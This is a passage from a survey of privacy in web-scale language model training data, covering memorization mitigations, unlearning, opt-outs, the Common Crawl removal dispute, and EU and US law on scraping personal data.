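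Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with and without its duplicates. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times, removing duplicates lowered the share the model could complete from 3.6% to 1.2%. The benefit faded for passages with hundreds of copies, probably because deduplication software misses some near-copies.

Dolma's deduplication had three stages. The first removed 53.2% of documents because their web addresses were repeated, the second removed 14.9% of the remaining documents as exact copies, and the third removed 18.7% of paragraphs. None of these stages removes an email address that appears on a thousand pages with different text around it. Deduplication therefore gives much less protection to a person whose details are widely quoted than to one whose details appear only on copies of a single page.

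### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Suppose two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are identical except for one record. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

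In differential privacy, ε bounds how much more likely any outcome can become because one record is in the training data, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When both are 0, the record has no effect. When ε is 2, the record can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the exceptions δ allows. Developers usually enforce these limits by capping each training example's influence on each model update and then adding random noise.

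Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, in this way and released it in 2025. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Google detected no memorization when it prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from the training data. The guarantee greatly reduced the model's quality, and Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

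The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. If someone's phone number appears in ten sequences, the combined bound is at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which guarantees practically nothing. To protect each person instead, the developer would need to know which documents concern the same person, and web text has no labels for that.

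Leaving some tokens out of the loss takes less compute but offers no such guarantee. The model still receives the omitted tokens as input but doesn't learn to predict them, which makes it harder for the model to reproduce a long passage exactly. The developers of Apertus, a family of open Swiss models from 2025, used this method, called the Goldfish objective. They report that it strongly suppressed verbatim recall while the models kept their performance on other tasks. A model might still memorize a short identifier if none of the identifier's tokens are left out.

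### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* that taking one person's data out of a corpus can affect other people too. Adding some people's personal data made models memorize up to 7.5 times as much of other people's. Models could also start to reproduce an identifier from early in training after they had seen similar ones later. This accounted for up to a third of the memorized identifiers in the experiments.

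Removing data could have a similar effect. When the team removed some identifiers and retrained the model, it memorized others that it had not reproduced before. One plausible reason is that similar strings compete. If two people called Maria have similar email addresses, a model may always complete "maria" with one of them. Removing that address from the corpus may make the other the most likely completion.

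Subramani, Ghate and Diab cite the same work as evidence that better filtering can also protect identifiers the filter misses. The two readings are compatible, because removing a large share of the identifiers can lower memorization overall, even if removing a few on request may expose someone else. A developer who honours deletion requests should therefore test whether the new model reveals the identifiers that remain in the corpus, as well as those that were removed.

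### Removal after training

The sure way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain it without that data, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Unlearning methods try to approximate the result by adjusting the existing model. The simplest method reverses the usual training step to raise the model's loss on a chosen passage.

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) found that training a model to forget chosen passages made them much harder to extract, with little damage to the general performance of larger models. Removing passages in small groups worked better than removing them all at once. A developer still has to know which passages to target, and a person asking for deletion may know only their own name.

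Other evidence suggests that unlearning often hides information without erasing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. Storing their parameters at lower precision, a common way to make models smaller, raised the figure to 83%. The tests used news articles and books, but the problem could well extend to personal data. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

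### Why opt-outs come too late

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to copy. Common Crawl says its crawler, CCBot, obeys these files. But the file only affects future visits, and only the site's owner can edit it, so people named on someone else's page can't block the crawler themselves.

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) suggest that many site owners withdrew permission after Common Crawl had crawled their sites. They examined English-language samples from the 50 most common web domains in a small version of CommonPool. About 353,000 samples came from sites whose robots.txt now mentions CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and 88.8% of those came from sites that bar it completely. Anyone who downloads CommonPool today still visits these sites, and the download software doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler by default.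 *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that the software obeys opt-out tags attached to individual images but ignores robots.txt.

One advantage of distributing links is that an image taken offline disappears from later downloads. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the audited sample no longer worked. However, the captions remain in the dataset, and people who downloaded the images earlier may still have copies.

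Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, offers a tool for people to find and remove their own data, but they will only look if they suspect they are in the dataset. Those who do find their data may still get little help. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset, and asked for their removal, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

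Corpus builders can apply current opt-outs to old snapshots. The Apertus developers left pages from earlier crawls out of their corpus when a site's later robots.txt excluded AI crawlers. This does not change the archive itself.

In November 2025, a public dispute arose over whether Common Crawl removes pages from its archive. Common Crawl had agreed to remove New York Times content and had confirmed a similar request from Danish publishers. According to Press Gazette, an investigation in The Atlantic, *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (Reisner, 2025), found that material from both was still available. The article also accused Common Crawl of apparently lying to publishers.

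Common Crawl's executive director denied this in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), writing that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools. Skrenta added that a "no captures" search result reflects how the index works, not what the archive contains.

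This reply concedes the main technical point, that a page can disappear from the search tool while its text stays in the downloadable files. Common Crawl could presumably publish replacement files without the pages, but it would have to rewrite very large files and rebuild the index that points into them. In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade group for US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. According to Search Engine Land, the group wrote that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying and later cited technical costs and delays that prevented full removal. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

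These complaints concern copyright, but a private person who asked for a page to be deleted would face the same obstacle. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received, which corpus builders could use to filter their own data. Neither the list nor a deletion by Common Crawl today would remove a page from the copies of C4 that people have already downloaded.

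## Whether collecting and training on this data is lawful

In the European Union, a company that scrapes personal data from the web needs a legal basis, even if the page is public. AI developers usually rely on legitimate interest, which can cover some scraping but is hard to apply to an indiscriminate crawl. The best-known case on this question ended in March 2026 without resolving it. US state privacy laws are more permissive because they exempt much publicly available information.

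### Why the GDPR covers public web pages

Personal data under the GDPR includes publicly available information. Collecting or storing it counts as processing, which is lawful only on one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Under Article 14, a company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person the source and, where relevant, whether it was publicly accessible.

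These duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. The GDPR also applies to controllers outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, so whether it applies can depend on when the data was collected. OpenAI told the Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy, that it had gathered its web data, partly from Common Crawl, before it offered any service in the EU. The authority's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) applied the GDPR from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched.

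*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, which combines a legal analysis with its audit of image data, suggests that crawling European sites might itself count as monitoring. European regulators claimed jurisdiction over Clearview AI, a US company that collected photographs of faces from the web. But Clearview's product was built to find individual people, so the argument is weaker for a general text crawl.

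### Legitimate interest and the open web

The fullest official guidance is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities. The EDPB adopted it on 7 July 2026 as a draft for consultation, which closed on 30 October. The law firm Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, 2026).

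The European Data Protection Board expects consent to be unworkable for most scraping because developers have no contact with the people on the pages. The Board also says that neither posting something publicly nor lacking a robots.txt file counts as consent to scraping, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026). This leaves private companies with legitimate interest as a legal basis. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

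The first condition is easy to meet. The Board accepts building a conversational assistant as a legitimate interest, and the developer of a general-purpose model can cite a broader commercial or research aim.

Necessity is harder to show. The Board warns that a developer may need to avoid scraping "a wide part of the internet", but Common Crawl's users want that breadth. Learning English does not seem to require the voter numbers and bank transactions in C4, but a model trained without names could hardly answer questions about history or politics.

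The third condition, the balancing test, depends on how private the data is, whether people can still exercise their rights after training, and what they could reasonably expect. For example, the Board says users can expect scraping on a freely accessible platform that permits it and tells them it may happen, but not on one that blocks crawlers and forbids the use of their data for AI.

In another example, a text model would generally pass. Its developer uses only freely accessible sources where people manifestly made the content public themselves, excludes copyrighted material, takes measures against memorization and publishes its sources. Few web-scale corpora fit this description. A page about a person often comes from someone else, as with the voter files and family trees in C4, and the person may not know it exists.

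### What the Board asks developers to do

Before collecting anything, a developer should:

- Consider synthetic data as a substitute for real personal data.
- Define precise criteria for what to collect.
- Leave out sites that by their nature hold sensitive data, such as platforms used mainly by minors, and filter out categories such as bank transactions and locations where possible.
- Leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors).

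The Board recommends that, after collection, developers search for strings with a recognisable format, such as phone and social security numbers, and replace, anonymise or pseudonymise personal data where feasible. It also recommends recording when the data was collected and checking samples for accuracy. Dolma already uses a similar format-based search, and both miss facts about someone's life that have no recognisable format. The steps before collection could do much more, because a crawler that skips a site collects none of the personal data on it, including medical histories.

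Those steps are of limited use to a developer who downloads an old crawl. The EDPB's draft covers developers that reuse someone else's dataset, but not "data brokers" that scrape and hold datasets for others without intending to train models themselves. Common Crawl appears to be such a broker, though this is an inference, since a nonprofit that gives its archive away is an unusual kind of broker. The GDPR could still apply to Common Crawl, because the Board notes that data protection law can apply to situations the draft excludes. Whether it does would depend on the territorial rules and on any exceptions for research or archiving.

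The law firm Sidley explains in *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) that the scraper and the developer who reuses its dataset are normally separate controllers, each responsible for its own processing. A developer using Common Crawl would therefore need its own legal basis and couldn't rely on the archive's.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objected to the gap in October 2026, arguing that if data brokers are left out, nobody will take the precautions that should come before collection. EPIC also wants the Board to state more firmly when developers cannot lawfully scrape for AI training, which in its view is nearly always. The first objection is stronger, because the draft's most effective measures depend on data brokers, which it does not cover.

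Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* argues that robots.txt is a poor legal test because the file can't distinguish personal data from anything else, and because a platform may block scraping of a post that its user wants to spread widely. Zyte sells scraping services, so it would benefit if the file mattered less. It is right that robots.txt doesn't show what an individual wants. But the balancing test is about what people can reasonably expect, and a site's published ban on scraping affects that whether or not they chose the ban.

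### Health, religion and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals a person's health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, among other things, unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The most promising exception for scrapers covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which might include a blogger's account of their own illness but would not include a review that describes a relative's illness.

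A crawler can't reliably tell these apart, so a strict reading would make almost any large crawl unlawful. To avoid that result, the Board draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a search engine. The court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". By analogy, the Board suggests that accidental collection of sensitive data is not automatically unlawful for an AI developer. According to Sidley's summary, this reasoning applies only if the processing resembles a search engine's, the collection is incidental, the data is hard to detect, and the developer has strong measures to prevent both collection and disclosure.

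The analogy between search engines and AI developers is weakest when someone complains. A search engine can stop showing a link, and the operator in that case could deal with sensitive pages on request. An AI developer can delete a page from its corpus and block certain outputs, but the model may still retain information from that page. Anyone relying on the ruling must also show that the collection was incidental, which is difficult if the crawl includes health forums.

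### Telling people, and correcting or erasing their data

Article 14 normally requires a controller to inform each person whose data it obtained from another source, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The Board considers this exception likely to apply to a collection that spans 20 years, covers thousands or millions of people and contains no direct identifiers. It reaches the opposite conclusion for 5,000 people in a closed group whose names and email addresses the developer holds.

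Developers who use the exception must still publish a notice that lists their sources as completely as possible. The Board recommends a searchable list of domains and page addresses, which would help only people who already suspect that a particular site exposed their data. LAION, the German nonprofit behind LAION-5B, published a notice with an email address for removal requests, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

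People also have rights to see their data, correct it, object to its use and, in many cases, have it erased. A developer can search a corpus for a name or an email address with some effort, but the Board admits that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the Board's candour but criticises it for not always adjusting its requirements to the limits it acknowledges.

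### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Erasure rights apply to a model only if it contains personal data. In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models contain none. It reasoned that a model stores only numerical relationships between tokens, which are often fragments of words. On this view, no stored number refers to a particular person, and an output containing someone's details does not prove that the details were in the model. People could therefore demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of the model. The authority also concluded that unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

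According to Garante Privacy, OpenAI similarly told the Italian authority that its model was not a database and that data should count as "dematerialised" once it has become tokens.

The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, which the Irish authority had requested. It rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, considering all means reasonably likely to be used. If a model fails this test, unlawful training can affect whether its later use is lawful. If it passes, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation.

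The disagreement is mainly about whether storing personal data in an unreadable form counts as storing it. Hamburg's argument about fragments would wrongly exclude compressed files, which nobody can read directly but which still contain whatever text a program can recover from them. The Board's test fits the evidence better, because a model that reproduces an unguessable email address has clearly kept something about the address's owner. Hamburg's position is more plausible for data that a model outputs only when prompted with a long passage from its training corpus, which most outsiders don't have. The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so developers and authorities can still disagree about a model that very rarely leaks personal data.

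### The cases against OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' data to others, Italy's data protection authority provisionally banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It agreed to lift the ban in April on several conditions, including that OpenAI publish a notice about training and give people who had never used ChatGPT a way to object. OpenAI later confirmed that it had offered non-users no opt-out before the authority intervened.

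In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The authority found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified any legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. The first draft of OpenAI's assessment dated from almost three months after the launch. This finding is narrower than a ruling against scraping, which is how the decision is sometimes described. The authority also found that OpenAI's privacy policy contained nothing about the use of people's data for training. It left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis, because OpenAI had by then established itself in Ireland.

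On 18 March 2026, Rome's court of first instance (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, one lead authority normally handles cases that affect several EU countries. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish infringements completed before 15 February 2024, when Ireland recognised OpenAI's establishment there. The court disagreed, holding that the authority should have transferred the case because it had not yet reached a final decision. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

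The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the unresolved issues (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). An Irish commissioner said in April that the authority can review whether developers apply the balancing test correctly (Newman, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, 2026).

Two complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, also ended up in Ireland. They concern false statements by ChatGPT, so they test the GDPR's accuracy rule more than the lawfulness of scraping. In April 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, noyb's founder. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that OpenAI had told Schrems it was impossible to prevent this. Yet OpenAI told the Italian authority that it handled correction requests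 by further training where possible and otherwise by filtering the output, which can suppress a wrong date without supplying the right one. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending late that year.

In March 2025, noyb filed the second complaint in Norway because ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the murderer of two of his children (noyb, 2025). The group asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust the model. The Irish authority took over as lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending around November 2026.

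Disputes over a platform's own users differ from those over scraped data because the platform can notify its users and offer an opt-out. Quinn, in *Irish Watchdog Probes X Over AI ‘Data Grab’*, reports an Irish inquiry into X's use of public posts to train its chatbot Grok. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on its users' public posts, partly because they could object. A person named in an old Common Crawl snapshot has usually had no such notice, so a ruling for a platform is of little help in judging whether training on scraped text is lawful.

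### The proposed change to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Commission's text kept the balancing test and gave people an unconditional right to object. A related change would allow sensitive data to remain in training sets if the developer had tried to keep it out and removing it would take disproportionate effort.

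The main argument for the change is legal certainty. Developers currently have to assess each case themselves and may learn years later that an authority disagrees, while the Board's answer on sensitive data relies on an analogy with search engines. The Commission says the package simplifies the rules while maintaining a high level of protection. The Board already accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis for some AI training, so a law that only confirmed this would change little.

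noyb's *AI* (2026), published on 21 September, argues that a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council goes much further. According to noyb, companies using personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest, even in data about people who had never been their customers. Schrems called this "digital expropriation". If that description is accurate, the draft would remove the balancing test, where the interests of the people in the data now count most. But noyb is campaigning against the proposal, and a leaked compromise text can change. The proposal was still before the Council in September 2026, and it can become law only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

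### Public information in US state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* compares the GDPR with the laws of California and Oregon, both of which exclude "publicly available" information from their definitions of personal data. The exclusion covers government records, widely distributed media and information that people lawfully made public themselves. The Florida and Michigan voter files in C4 are personal data under the GDPR, but a company could plausibly treat them as exempt government records under the California or Oregon law, even though they list home addresses.

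The audit team argues that the exemption does not cover an entire web crawl. For information that people posted themselves, California requires a company to have a reasonable basis to believe that the person lawfully made it public, and Oregon has a similar standard. Crawlers collect pages without checking whether they meet these standards. California also excludes information that someone shared with a restricted audience. The argument is persuasive for leaked documents and reposted résumés, but less so for news articles and openly published blogs, some of which the team accepts could be exempt. The courts have yet to settle the question.

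Oregon also requires consent for sensitive data, including any child's data. The team says this applies even to data from public websites, but the exemption could still remove the requirement, because data must count as personal before it can count as sensitive. California's law covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds. Since 2025, Oregon's has also covered nonprofits that handle data on at least 100,000 residents and either do business in the state or target its residents. The team wants states to exclude indiscriminately scraped data from the exemption unless the company can show that the person knowingly permitted unrestricted reuse.
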